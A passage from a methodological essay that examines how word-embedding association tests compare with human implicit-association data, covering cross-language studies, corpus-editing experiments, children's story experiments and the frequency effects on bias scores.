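Charlesworth and colleagues report that none of these rates differed from chance. Their test statistics imply that they set chance at 50 per cent, although a random guess among the four groups would be right 25 per cent of the time. A fairer baseline is to put every occupation in the largest group, which would be right for 48, 33 and 53 per cent of occupations. The vectors did better than this wherever gender was involved and slightly worse for race and class. When the researchers kept only occupations with a clear profile, such as fewer than 30 or more than 70 per cent women, the vectors were right for about 70 per cent of occupations for every pair of characteristics. The statistics imply that only 42, 33 and 27 occupations had such a profile.

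Word vectors match people's attitudes most closely on well-known associations, such as those of flowers and insects. Tests on these associations therefore give much less evidence about how well vectors match attitudes toward the many concepts on which people hold mild or mixed views.

### Twenty-five languages

Another weakness of agreement across topics is that topics differ in many ways. Comparing populations on a single topic avoids this problem and tests whether each population's text matches its own attitudes. In 2020, two psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison did this for the association of men with careers and women with family.

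The human data came from 657,335 people in 39 countries who took the gender and career IAT on Project Implicit's website between 2005 and 2016. Every country had at least 400 participants, and the median was 1,145. People in all 39 countries linked men with careers, with an average D of 0.38. Scores varied somewhat with age, sex and whether the stereotype-breaking pairing came first, so the psychologists used a regression to remove these effects from each person's score before averaging. The adjusted country averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03, so the differences the study examines are small compared with the bias that all the countries share.

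For the text analysis, the researchers used the most widely spoken language of each country, which left 25 languages. Native speakers translated lists of eight career words, eight family words, and general words such as *man* and *woman*, which replaced first names because names have no translation. The Filipino translations came from dictionaries. Where nouns have male and female forms, as Spanish *niños* and *niñas* do, the researchers compared male words with male forms and female words with female forms. They computed a WEAT effect size for each language from vectors trained on its Wikipedia and, for 20 of the languages, another from vectors trained on film and television subtitles.

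Before comparing languages, they checked the vectors against people's ratings of 4,671 English words from feminine to masculine. The ratings correlated at 0.63 with gender scores from vectors trained on subtitles and at 0.59 with scores from vectors trained on Wikipedia.

| Measure of the language | IAT score | Self-reported association | Women among science and technology graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
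| Career and family score, Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.34 | −0.19 |
| Career and family score, subtitles | 0.50 | −0.08 | −0.55 |
| Share of job titles with male and female forms | 0.57 | 0.11 | −0.35 |

All three correlations with the IAT are significant, as is the −0.55, but none of the correlations with self-report is. Speakers of languages whose text linked men more closely with careers tended to make that link more strongly on the IAT. When the psychologists used only Wikipedia articles that had not been translated from another language, the correlation with the IAT rose to 0.60.

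The size of these correlations is very uncertain. The correlation of 0.50 for subtitles is based on 20 languages, and its confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.77. The 25 languages also belong to only eight families, and speakers of related languages such as Danish, Norwegian and Swedish share much besides vocabulary, so there are fewer independent cases than languages. However, the text scores are also noisy, which hides part of any real relationship. Across languages, the scores from Wikipedia and from subtitles correlated at only 0.51, although both were meant to measure the same thing.

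Everyone took the IAT in English, whatever their first language. The psychologists consider this a conservative design, because differences between languages should show less clearly when the test isn't in those languages. That is reasonable, but countries also differ in how easily people read English, which could separately affect scores.

### Population age and job titles

A more serious worry is that some other difference between the countries explains the link between text and IAT scores. The psychologists found that countries with older populations had stronger associations (r = 0.61 across languages), even after adjusting for each participant's age. Their published correlations imply that, with a population's median age held constant, the correlation between text and IAT scores falls to about 0.43 for Wikipedia and 0.41 for subtitles. Only the Wikipedia correlation remains significant,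 and only just.

The strength of the association in text also rose with national income (r = 0.58). This could happen without any difference in stereotypes, because richer countries tend to have larger Wikipedias, and more text gives cleaner vectors, which can give larger effect sizes. The subtitles are a partial check on this because they come from a different source, but the amount of subtitled text also varies between languages.

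The psychologists then examined grammar and vocabulary to get closer to a cause. Some languages have separate words for men and women in the same job, as English has *waiter* and *waitress*. These features change slowly and do not depend on what a writer wants to say. A Spanish writer encouraging men to become nurses must still choose between *enfermero* and *enfermera*, while a Finnish writer discouraging them uses a neutral word. If speakers of languages with more gendered titles have stronger associations, it is harder to argue that language merely reflects attitudes.

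Researchers translated 20 occupations into all 25 languages and counted how many had different male and female forms. The share of occupations with different forms correlated with Implicit Association Test (IAT) scores at 0.57. This share and the career and family score from text each predicted IAT scores separately. Together they accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in IAT scores when the text came from subtitles and 45 per cent when it came from Wikipedia.

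The argument from stability is weaker than it looks, because grammatical gender, the most stable of these features, made no detectable difference. Speakers of the 12 languages that have it scored about the same as speakers of the 13 that do not. Job titles change more easily, and a society that cares less about a worker's sex may stop marking it in job titles, in which case the titles would reflect attitudes.

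The psychologists also suggest that gendered job titles may help to explain why text and IAT scores agree. But the share of job titles that are gendered correlates only weakly with the career and family score, at 0.28 for subtitles and 0.18 for Wikipedia. It correlates strongly with how gendered the occupation words are in the vectors (0.60 and 0.77), as expected, because a separate female form appears in text about women. So gendered titles may matter for the IAT, but they cannot explain much of the agreement between IAT scores and scores from the original word lists.

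The psychologists say their correlations are consistent both with language shaping stereotypes and with language only reflecting them. They list evidence that could distinguish the two: whether changes in text come before or after changes in IAT scores, whether bilingual people respond differently in their two languages, and what happens when an experimenter changes the text people read.

### British and American English

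A smaller comparison in the same study avoids many of the problems with countries and translation by using British and American speakers, who share a language and took identical tests. From the 95 IATs that Bhatia and Walasek later analysed, the psychologists chose the 31 whose stimuli were words common enough in both a British and an American corpus. They trained vectors on equal amounts of British and American text and computed each topic's effect size in both. Then they tested whether a topic with a stronger association in British text also had a stronger association in British people.

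The researchers explored 15 per cent of the data, registered an analysis plan and only then received the rest, which guards against choosing an analysis because it happens to work. The prediction held, with a regression coefficient of −0.05 and a standard error of 0.02 (the sign depends only on how they coded the two countries).

A general tendency of vectors to separate word lists would not produce agreement this specific. But the effect is small, and only 1,522 of the 27,045 sessions were British, about 49 per topic. Across the 31 topics, the differences in text and the differences in people correlated at 0.3, which would give a p-value of about 0.10 if each topic counted as one observation. The regression result is firmer because it counts thousands of people, but they were all responding to the same 31 topics, and the number of topics limits how far the finding extends to other topics.

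### Averages and word frequency

A correlation between averages is a poor guide to individuals. In the comparison of languages, participants' ages correlated at only 0.06 with their own IAT scores, while countries' median ages correlated at 0.64 with their average scores. Averaging removes the differences between individuals, which make up most of the variation. According to *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes*, studies that relate attitudes to behaviour likewise tend to find much larger effects across places than across people. The correlations of about 0.5 between text and IAT scores therefore don't measure how well text predicts the attitudes of a particular speaker of Polish or Korean.

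Averages also make it easier for a third factor to produce the whole correlation. This happened in the study of US regions, where the relative frequency of Black and White names explained the whole link between WEAT scores and racial animus. Suppose, with invented figures, that the text score and animus correlate at 0.50, and that each correlates at 0.70 with the relative frequency of the names. The correlation that remains after allowing for frequency is

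(0.50 − 0.70 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.70²) = 0.02

so nothing is left for the content of the associations to explain. The regional text did carry information about attitudes, but the information lay in how often people mentioned the names. A researcher who only wanted to predict animus could use it. It would not show that the vectors had absorbed unpleasant associations with Black people.

The other studies are vulnerable to the frequency problem to different degrees. The comparison of languages is less vulnerable, because *man* and *woman* are common in every language and no list depends on rare names. Male words could still outnumber female ones by more in some languages than in others, probably depending on women's place in public life. In the study of 95 topics, Bhatia and Walasek attribute the wrong prediction about old people to a rare phrase, so frequency clearly can distort their scores.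 It may also make their predictions more accurate, if writers mention popular things more often.

Joseph and Morgan tested whether word frequency helped explain how well embeddings agreed with surveys. Across their four data sets, the only consistent predictor was how far a belief lay from the middle of the scale. Vectors for rarer labels were therefore not reliably less accurate, but frequency could still affect the scores themselves, as the regional result suggests.

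Adding the words' relative frequency to the regression would directly test whether the text score still predicts people's attitudes. Ninety-five topics would be enough for this test, but twenty-five languages probably would not, because population age, national income and job titles are already possible explanations for the same small differences.

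## Experiments that change the text or what people read

Speakers of languages whose text links men more closely with careers tend to show a stronger link between the two on the IAT. That correlation is not enough to establish whether the text affected the speakers, or how much of the vectors' scores came from the text rather than the training method. Answering these questions requires experiments, which are much easier to run on vectors than on people.

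### Removing articles from the corpus

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, measured how much each article in a corpus contributes to a WEAT effect size d. The contribution of an article is

d(whole corpus) − d(corpus without the article)

Retraining the vectors once for every article would take far too long, so they estimated the difference. GloVe fits its vectors to a table of counts, and subtracting one article's counts changes the table only for the words in that article. The method keeps the neighbours' vectors and the constants fixed, and moves each affected word vector by a single step:

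new vector ≈ old vector − (curvature)⁻¹ × (change in slope)

The slope and curvature describe how GloVe's fitting error changes as the word's vector moves. Training stops where the slope is about zero. Removing some co-occurrence counts makes the slope nonzero, and the step moves the vector to roughly where the slope is zero again. A WEAT uses only a few dozen words, so the method updates few vectors for each article.

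The experiment used 29,344 articles from the Simple English Wikipedia and 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. One WEAT measured the association of science and the arts with male and female terms, and the other measured the association of instruments and weapons with pleasant and unpleasant words. The effect size for science and the arts was 1.14 in the *Times* and 0.96 in Wikipedia. For instruments and weapons, it was 1.32 in the *Times* and 0.11 in Wikipedia, where it was not significant.

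To check the estimates, Brunet and colleagues removed sets of 10 to 10,000 articles and retrained the vectors five times for each set. The estimated and measured effects agreed closely (r² of at least 0.985 for both tests on both corpora). Removing the sets chosen for their estimated influence changed the effect size significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with two of 36 for random sets.

Removing 1,000 well-chosen articles from the *New York Times* text, 0.07 per cent of the total, reversed the link between science and men in GloVe vectors. Removing 10,000 reduced the same effect in word2vec vectors from 1.35 to 0.11, although the researchers had chosen the articles for their influence on GloVe. The vectors still solved analogies as well as before. These results are direct evidence that the text causes the association in the vectors. Because the effect also shrank in word2vec, it is unlikely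 to be a quirk of GloVe.

The reversal also shows how fragile a WEAT can be. No single article contributed more than about 0.5 per cent of the effect, but removing a thousand articles that each contribute 0.1 per cent in the same direction is enough to cancel it. Many of the most influential articles contained *astronomy* or *hers*, the rarest words in their lists. The vector for a rare word depends on few sentences, and a WEAT gives that word as much weight as *science* or *she*. The rarer a word was, the further the removals moved it relative to the other words in the test (r² = 0.828 with the logarithm of its frequency). So it would be wrong to conclude that 0.07 per cent of the newspaper held all of its association between science and men.

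The influential articles that strengthened the association included obituaries of male astronomers and an article about a gunman in Iowa. Those that weakened it most included several on oestrogen research and one headed "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", which reported on the gap in pay and recognition. Although that article describes women's disadvantage in science, it weakened the association because the vectors depend only on which words appear near each other, and it puts words for women near words for science.

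### Swapping men and women

Deleting articles changes a corpus in many ways at once. A cleaner experiment changes only the gender of the people in the text. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) did this in *It's All in the Name*, using Wikipedia and Gigaword, a newswire collection. In one version they added a copy of the corpus with the words in a list of gendered pairs swapped, so that "the woman cleaned the kitchen" also appeared as "the man cleaned the kitchen". In another they picked half of the documents at random and swapped both gendered words and first names in place, using 2,500 pairs of male and female names matched for how common and how gendered they were. They then trained word2vec on each version and ran three WEATs from the *Science* paper. The table gives the effect sizes.

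| Corpus and test | Original text | Words swapped in a copy | Words and names swapped in half the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword, mathematics and arts | 1.32 | 0.67 | −0.19 |
| Gigaword, science and arts | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Gigaword, career and family | 1.74 | 1.79 | 1.45 |
| Wikipedia, mathematics and arts | 1.64 | 1.58 | 1.05 |
| Wikipedia, science and arts | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.37 |

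In Gigaword, swapping gendered words and names made the results of the two tests on school subjects non-significant. The vectors' agreement with people's ratings of word similarity barely changed (from 0.385 to 0.380), so the swap removed the gender association with little other damage to the vectors. The career and family test uses first names, and its result did not change when the researchers swapped only words such as *he* and *she*, as one would expect if the association comes from the particular words near each name.

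The remaining effects are harder to explain. After the researchers add a mirrored copy of the text, *he* and *she* have almost the same neighbours, yet the effect for mathematics and the arts in Wikipedia fell only from 1.64 to 1.58. This may be partly because the effect size stays the same if swapping shrinks every word's association score by the same proportion. Hall Maudslay and colleagues published effect sizes but not the gaps between association scores, so we can't tell from their table how much association survived. The word lists also include *hers*, which has no exact male counterpart, and names outside the 2,500 pairs kept their original contexts.

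Some associations also survived among words that have no gender. The researchers took the 5,000 words that leaned most towards men or women in the original vectors and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. In the vectors from the swapped Wikipedia, it still sorted 88.9 per cent of the other 4,000 correctly. Stereotypically female topics presumably still appear near each other whoever the sentences are about. Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that such groupings need not reflect a stereotype, since *engineer* and *car* would belong together even in a world without gender.

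### Counts, vectors and shuffled words

If the text supplies the associations, simple counts should show them before any training takes place. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, compared counts with trained vectors on the WEFAT's occupations and names. Their count-based score for a word w is

score(w) = log [ p(w | female terms) / p(w | male terms) ]

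where p(w | female terms) is the share of the words near *she*, *woman* and so on that are w. In a Wikipedia corpus *nurse* scored 1.316, and since e^1.316 is about 3.73, *nurse* makes up 3.7 times as large a share of the words near female terms as of the words near male terms.

| Correlation with the share of women | Skip-gram | GloVe | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
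| Names | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The counts matched the labour market as well as the vectors did, so compression is not needed to explain the match. Raw counts gave much weaker results on free associations in the pilot work behind the *Science* paper, but that task was different. Valentini and colleagues pooled eight female terms and eight male ones, most of them very common, and ignored any word that appeared fewer than 100 times. Free association concerns pairs of single words, many of which seldom appear together even in a large corpus. Compression helps there because it uses evidence from other words that appear in similar contexts.

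That borrowing also adds associations that direct counts leave out. *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence* (Rekabsaz, West and colleagues, 2018) traced which shared contexts pushed a job title towards the female or male terms. *Midwife* and *nurse* pushed *physician* towards the female terms, while *billionaire* and *banker* pushed *CEO* towards the male terms. The researchers count such influences as errors, and scores built from direct co-occurrence correlated better with US employment statistics. But employment is the wrong standard for judging whether vectors resemble people. A person may well link physicians with women partly through nurses, so a measure that removes the indirect route could predict employment better and IAT results worse.

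Brunet and colleagues also found that some of the articles with the largest effect on the science test contained none of its science or arts words, only synonyms. They then compared GloVe with a table of adjusted counts for the same newspaper, using cosine similarity on both. Across 2,000 random sets of words, the table's effect sizes accounted for 72.5 per cent of the variation in GloVe's. Word2vec and GloVe effect sizes shared 80.3 per cent of their variation. Some of the unexplained variation is random variation between training runs, so the choice of method probably has some effect, but a smaller one than these figures suggest.

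*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) isolates an effect of the method by randomly shuffling all the words of a corpus, which preserves how often each word appears but destroys every real association between words. Vectors trained on the shuffled text should therefore show no systematic gender scores. But the scores still depended on word frequency, as they did with the original text, where skip-gram and GloVe both tended to place common words nearer the male terms. A count-based score did not have this problem, although it was slightly male at all frequencies. Most of the pattern across words therefore comes from the text, but a small difference between a common word and a rare one may come from the method alone. Testing whether training also exaggerates real associations requires a measure on the same scale as the counts, such as the relational inner product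 association (RIPA).

### Stories read to children

The evidence that text changes people's associations is thin by comparison. Block, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children's implicit gender stereotypes*, knew of only one earlier experiment that tried to change children's implicit gender stereotypes. They tested 336 children aged six to eleven at a science centre in the Pacific Northwest. A research assistant read each child two short stories about a boy and a girl who grow up doing what they liked as children. In the stereotypical version, the boys liked mathematics and the girls liked reading. The counter-stereotypical version reversed this, and a neutral version replaced the subjects with swimming and tennis. Each child then took an IAT that paired boys and girls with mathematics and reading.

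| Stories | Children | Average D | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 100 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Neutral | 115 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Counter-stereotypical | 103 | 0.02 | 0.34 |

The stereotypical and counter-stereotypical groups differed by 0.49 standard deviations (p < 0.001). This is the study's most reliable result, because the researchers assigned children to these two versions at random. They tested the neutral group a few months later, so the difference between stereotypical and neutral stories (0.30, p = 0.036) could partly reflect differences between the children. The difference of 0.21 between neutral and counter-stereotypical stories was not significant. Detecting a difference that small four times out of five would take about 355 children per group, so this result does not rule out an effect of counter-stereotypical stories.

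The study did not measure the children's associations before the stories, so it cannot show how any one child changed. With random assignment, that is not a serious flaw. More importantly, the children took the test straight after the stories. A child who has just heard about two girls who love mathematics may find the unusual pairing easier for a few minutes without having learned anything lasting. Block and colleagues cite work on adults in which the effects of many interventions on implicit racial bias vanished within 24 hours. They also cite longer-lasting results in children, including a reduction in racial bias up to four weeks after the children watched television programmes that countered stereotypes.

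In the earlier experiment, by Galdi and colleagues, six-year-olds coloured in a picture. Girls whose picture showed a girl solving a mathematics problem and a boy failing had weaker associations between mathematics and boys than other girls did. Boys' associations did not change, and a picture of a boy succeeding did not strengthen the stereotype. Block and colleagues found that stories affected boys and girls alike, and that stereotypical stories probably do strengthen the stereotype, so the two experiments agree only in part. Children's scores can also differ between studies. *No relationship between gender stereotypes and mental rotation in preschool girls* found no significant implicit stereotype about spatial ability in kindergarten girls (d = 0.15), and the small difference was in the opposite direction to the one in an earlier study with the same test.

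Stories are also a poor imitation of the text that word vectors are learned from. The assistant told the children to imagine knowing the characters, and the children answered 98 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly. They were learning about four people they had read about closely, whereas word2vec learns from millions of passing mentions. Block and colleagues also summarise experiments that are closer to this mechanism, in which children heard statements about invented groups ("Squarefaces are good and Longfaces are bad") or repeatedly saw a new category together with a property. Both methods quickly produced implicit attitudes. The children had no earlier experience of these groups, so the statements and pairings must have been the source. It is less clear that the same exposure would shift an association that a child already has.

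### The contents of children's books

If children pick up associations from reading, their books must contain them. Crawfurd, Saintis-Miller and Todd (2024), in *Sexist textbooks*, analysed 1,255 English-language school textbooks from 34 countries, containing 37 million words. They counted which words occurred near male and female words, trained word embeddings, and analysed the grammar of sentences to see who did what. In 28 countries the books mentioned women and girls less often than men and boys. Female characters were more closely associated with the home and appearance, and less with work and achievement. They typically worked as nurses, teachers or housekeepers. The books also described them as more passive, but in more positive terms.

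Crawfurd and colleagues summarise similar findings for American history textbooks and for 1,000 award-winning American children's books. A study of 247 best-selling books for children under five in the United States and Canada found that many contained the stereotype Block and colleagues later tested, that girls are better at reading and boys at mathematics.

These studies show that the material is there for children to learn from, but not that children learn it. Countries whose textbooks mention women more often also have higher incomes and stronger legal rights for women, so children there would see different examples outside school too.

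### Three explanations of the agreement

The agreement between vectors and people has three possible causes, and they can operate together. Each predicts a different result when something changes.

| Explanation | What to change | What should change as a result |
|---|---|---|
| People learn associations from language | What people read or hear | Their IAT scores |
| People's associations shape their language | People's associations | What they go on to write |
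| Language and people both reflect the world | Who does which job, for example | Text and IAT scores, each without help from the other |

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues called the first explanation a new "null hypothesis" for the origins of prejudice, though they said they did not necessarily expect it to be true in most cases. The label is misleading because a null hypothesis normally states that there is no effect, whereas this one makes a strong causal claim about how people learn, which needs evidence. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* favours the third explanation for occupations and takes the match between its vectors and British employment figures as a sign that the vectors reflect the world. Garg and colleagues found that vectors follow stereotype ratings more closely than employment counts. This counts against the third explanation as a complete account, but it fits the other two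 equally well.

Invented groups can separate the three, because there are no facts about them and nobody has an opinion of them yet. Suppose researchers write passages about two fictional peoples, the Ardans and the Belts, and vary only the words near each name. In one version, the Ardans hold a meeting on a peaceful, sunny morning and the Belts hold the same meeting during an outbreak of disease. The other version swaps the names. Neither passage describes what the two peoples are like. The researchers randomly assign readers to a version, give them an IAT the same day and another a month later, and then ask them to write a story about both groups. They also add each set of passages to a large corpus, repeated often enough to give the names stable vectors, and retrain the word embeddings.

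If readers' scores vary with the neighbouring words, as the vectors do, co-occurrence in language alone can produce an association. If the stories readers write show the same pattern, people also pass associations into language. A third version could separate co-occurrence from meaning with sentences such as "nobody has ever found the Ardans to be cruel". Training would probably move the vector for *Ardans* towards *cruel*, but a reader who understood the sentence might not associate the two.

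Such an experiment would show whether language can change associations, but not how much it has shaped people's real associations over a lifetime. Studying that requires changing what people ordinarily read for months. In most of the countries that Crawfurd and colleagues studied, the government supplies the approved textbooks, so when a ministry replaces a set, it could introduce the new books in randomly chosen districts a year before the others. Pupils in all districts would take an IAT before the change and again at the end of the year. They would live in the same society with the same mix of nurses and engineers, so a difference in scores between the early and late districts would have to come from the books or from how teachers used them.

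## Mathematical analysis of the association score

Even when researchers trained word vectors on shuffled text, the vectors' gender scores depended on word frequency, so part of a WEAT result can come from the method rather than from any association. Estimating how large that part might be requires knowing which quantities word2vec and GloVe are trained to reproduce.

### The table behind the vectors

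Word associations can be arranged in a table with a row for every word, a column for every neighbour and a measure of association in each cell. Factorising the table means finding a short vector for each row and each column, so that the inner product of a row's vector and a column's vector is close to the number in their cell. Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that word2vec's skip-gram with negative sampling has the same goal as factorising such a table, although word2vec never builds one.

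The argument follows from how negative sampling works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus supplies a million pairs of words and neighbours. *Door* is the word in 1,000 of them and *she* is the neighbour in 10,000, so chance alone would bring them together 10 times. In fact they appear together 20 times. If the program draws five random pairs for every real one, it sees *door* with *she* in 20 real pairs and about 50 random ones. Training treats the inner product as the logarithm of the odds that a pair is real, and the best fit is

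w · c = log(20 / 50) = log(20 / 10) − log 5 = 0.69 − 1.61 = −0.92

The term log(20 / 10) compares the actual count with the count expected by chance. Its name is pointwise mutual information (PMI), and the general result for k random pairs per real one is

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k, where PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))]

GloVe comes close to fitting the same table as word2vec. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) derives the method's equation from the probability of finding one word near another, and moves the logarithm of each word's total count into a learned constant. *Linking GloVe with word2vec* (2014) shows that GloVe's solution has these learned constants where word2vec's has the logarithms of the word counts. If training set the constants to those logarithms, both methods would fit the same table up to a fixed shift, but training doesn't have to set them that way.

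The table gives an exact meaning to "no association". *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) defines a word as neutral between two attribute words if its two cells are equal. For PMI, this means that the word makes up the same share of the words near each attribute word. If *he* is the neighbour in 30,000 of the million pairs and *she* in 10,000, *door* is neutral when it appears near *he* 60 times and near *she* 20 times. The definition applies to one pair at a time, so a word that is neutral between *man* and *woman* may still be more strongly associated with *policeman* than with *policewoman*. The definition is less clear-cut for GloVe. Equal cells in a table of raw logarithmic counts would mean that *door* appears equally often near *he* and *she*, which is a different idea of neutrality when *he* is three times as common.

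### A neutral word with a score above zero

The factorisation concerns the inner product of one word's first vector and another's second vector, whereas a WEAT compares first vectors with each other. Ethayarajh and colleagues connect the two by assuming that training reproduces the table exactly and that the second vectors are the first ones multiplied by a constant. A neutral word w then has the same inner product with both attribute words, x and y. Cosine similarity, however, also divides by the lengths of the vectors:

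s(w) = (w · x) / (|w| |x|) − (w · y) / (|w| |y|)

Say both inner products are 2, w has length 2, x has length 4 and y has length 5. The cosines are 2 / 8 = 0.25 and 2 / 10 = 0.20, and the neutral word scores 0.05. Earlier work had found that the square of a vector's length is a linear function of the logarithm of the word's frequency. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore conclude that a neutral word scores zero only if the two attribute words are equally common. (They overlook one exception: if both inner products are zero, so are both cosines, whatever the lengths.)

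They also conclude that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias. The algebra doesn't show this, because unequal vector lengths can hide an association as well as create a false one. If the inner product with y were 2.5 instead of 2, the word would be more strongly associated with y, but both cosines would be 0.25 and the score would be zero.

A full WEAT also subtracts the scores of one group of target words from those of the other, which removes some of the distortion. If *curtain* had the same length and inner products as *door*, both would score 0.05, with no gap between them. If *curtain* had the same length but inner products of 1 instead of 2, its cosines would be 0.125 and 0.10, and the two neutral words would differ by 0.025. That is as large as the gap between mathematics and the arts in the *Science* paper's GloVe vectors. The lengths here are invented, so the comparison shows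 only that the effect need not be negligible.

According to the counts in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, *he* appears 11.8 million times in the English Wikipedia and *she* 3.5 million times. *Man* is nearly twice as common as *woman*, and *hers* appears fewer than 6,000 times. These differences are larger than Ethayarajh and colleagues assumed when they thought that the problem often goes unnoticed with gender because words such as *man* and *woman* are about equally common. Researchers seldom check the frequencies of pleasant and unpleasant words.

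The assumptions are a weaker part of the proof. No embedding can reproduce the table exactly, because a pair of words that never appear together has a PMI of minus infinity. Levy and Goldberg measured how far real skip-gram vectors trained on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia fell short of the best possible value of the training goal. With 100 numbers per vector the shortfall was 8 to 39 per cent, depending on the number of random pairs, and with 1,000 it was 6 to 7 per cent. The fit is probably better for very common words such as *she*, because cells with higher counts carry more weight. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) writes the training goal in a form that makes this weighting explicit.

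The assumption that the second vectors are scaled copies of the first is harder to defend. Two synonyms with the same neighbours have the same row in the table, so exact factorisation can give them the same vector. The inner product of their vectors then equals that of either vector with itself. If inner products between first vectors also measured direct co-occurrence, the synonyms would have to appear near each other as often as each appears near itself, but synonyms may never appear together. The proof therefore describes an idealised embedding, and experiments are needed to show whether frequency distorts scores in real ones.

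### Changing how common a word is

In one such experiment, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, trained skip-gram, GloVe and fastText vectors on shuffled Wikipedia text and compared random pairs of words. The average similarity of a pair should not have depended on how common the two words were, but it did in all three methods, and pairs of common words were especially similar. The pattern persisted in all 78 combinations of training settings they tried, which included different window sizes and numbers of random pairs.

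Their results also suggest that dividing by vector length, which Ethayarajh and colleagues blamed, is not the only source of the problem. Similarity based on straight-line distance depended on word frequency too. After the researchers scaled all the vectors to length 1, the two directions in which the vectors varied most followed word frequency. So both the direction and the length of a vector reflect frequency, and a score that avoids dividing by length may still depend on it.

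In another experiment, they deleted random sentences containing *he* from the original Wikipedia until the word appeared a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while *she* stayed above three million. Random deletion leaves the mix of words around *he* roughly unchanged, so a measure of association should hardly change. They then scored about 4,400 words by their similarity to *she* minus their similarity to *he*.

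- In skip-gram vectors, only the scores of very common words changed. They moved towards *she*.
- In fastText vectors, words of every frequency moved towards *she*, until all of them leaned female on average.
- In GloVe vectors, common words moved towards *she* and rare words towards *he*. With *he* at its rarest, *war* and *battle* looked more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* looked more male than *wrestler*.

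The researchers found similar results with *African* and *European* and with *rich* and *poor*. The largest reversals come from an extreme case where *she* is more than 300 times as common as *he*.

In a WEAT, the fastText shift would largely cancel, because both groups of target words move together. The GloVe shift would not cancel if one group of targets were more common, because common targets move towards the more common attribute words and rare targets towards the rarer ones. Word frequency is therefore most likely to distort the test when it differs both between the two target lists and between the two attribute lists.

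The test on names may be such a case. African American names are rarer than European American ones, so if the pleasant words were more common than the unpleasant words, GloVe could place the European American names nearer the pleasant words even if writers' attitudes had no effect. The published effect size of 1.41 can't show whether this happened, but anyone with the corpus could count the words to check whether the pleasant ones were more common.

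### Whether training amplifies associations

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a replacement for the association score, the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a pair of attribute words x and y it is

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

This score measures how far w extends in the direction from y to x. In the example above, both inner products are 2, so the neutral word scores zero whatever the lengths of x and y. With several pairs, such as *woman* and *man* or *she* and *he*, the researchers use the first principal component of the differences, which is the main direction they share.

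If training reproduced the table exactly, the RIPA of a word in skip-gram vectors would equal

constant × log [p(w | x) / p(w | y)]

where the constant depends on x and y but not on w. Apart from the constant, this is the count-based score that matched the labour market as well as vectors did. The formula gives the association that the corpus alone would produce, and the actual RIPA gives the association in the vectors, so the difference between them is the effect of training.

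The researchers made this comparison for skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, using ten gendered pairs. The table shows the average size of the association, ignoring its direction.

| Words | Number | In the corpus | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition, such as *queen* | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Stereotyped, such as *nurse* | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Random words outside both groups | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 |

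Training roughly doubled the association for words with a clear link to gender (p < 0.001 for both groups) and left the random words unchanged on average (p = 0.84). Negative scores indicate a female association. *Nurse* went from −0.190 to −1.047, while *architect* changed from slightly female (−0.063) to male (0.162). *Doctor* had a female association in the corpus and moved closer to zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to shared contexts, the same indirect influence that Rekabsaz and colleagues found for job titles.

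The researchers had to estimate the constant in the formula. A wrong value would inflate or shrink all the corpus figures together, so it could not easily explain why two groups grew while the third stayed the same. Their choice of words is a more serious concern. The stereotyped words came from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had found in word vectors, such as "man is to woman as doctor is to nurse". Choosing words because they look gendered in word vectors favours a finding of amplification. The null result for random words is also less secure than it looks. Averages that ignore direction include the noise in the counts, and compression reduces that noise, which could offset a modest amplification of real associations.

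Training pushed the vectors for *nurse*, *housekeeper* and *architect* in the same directions in which Garg and colleagues had found them to exaggerate the actual share of women or men in those occupations. Some of the exaggeration may therefore come from the algorithm. If so, any resemblance to human associations would come partly from how people and algorithms learn, and not only from the text.

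### One word on each side

The other proposition of Ethayarajh and colleagues concerns the effect size when each target list has only one word. With scores s₁ and s₂, the numerator is s₁ − s₂. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, so

d = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) = 2 or −2

The effect size reaches its limit no matter how small the difference in association is. The researchers showed this with neutral words, and also showed that they could get an association in either direction by choosing different attribute words.

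| Target words | Attribute words | Test statistic | Effect size | Leans more male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *door*, *curtain* | *masculine*, *feminine* | 0.021 | 2 | *door* |
| *door*, *curtain* | *woman*, *man* | 0.071 | 2 | *curtain* |
| *dog*, *cat* | *masculine*, *feminine* | 0.063 | 2 | *dog* |
| *dog*, *cat* | *womanly*, *manly* | 0.001 | 2 | *cat* |

The researchers call these results highly significant because the published formula gives p = 0. But with only two possible divisions, that formula always gives 0 when the statistic is positive and 0.5 when it is negative.

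The original tests had between 6 and 32 words in each target list, and the proposition does not cover them. Its logic does extend to longer lists in a milder form. If a program divides 2n target words at random into two equal groups, the average of d² over all the divisions is exactly 4 / (2n − 1), whatever the scores are. The typical effect size produced by chance is the square root of that figure:

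| Words per target list | Typical effect size by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 0.60 |
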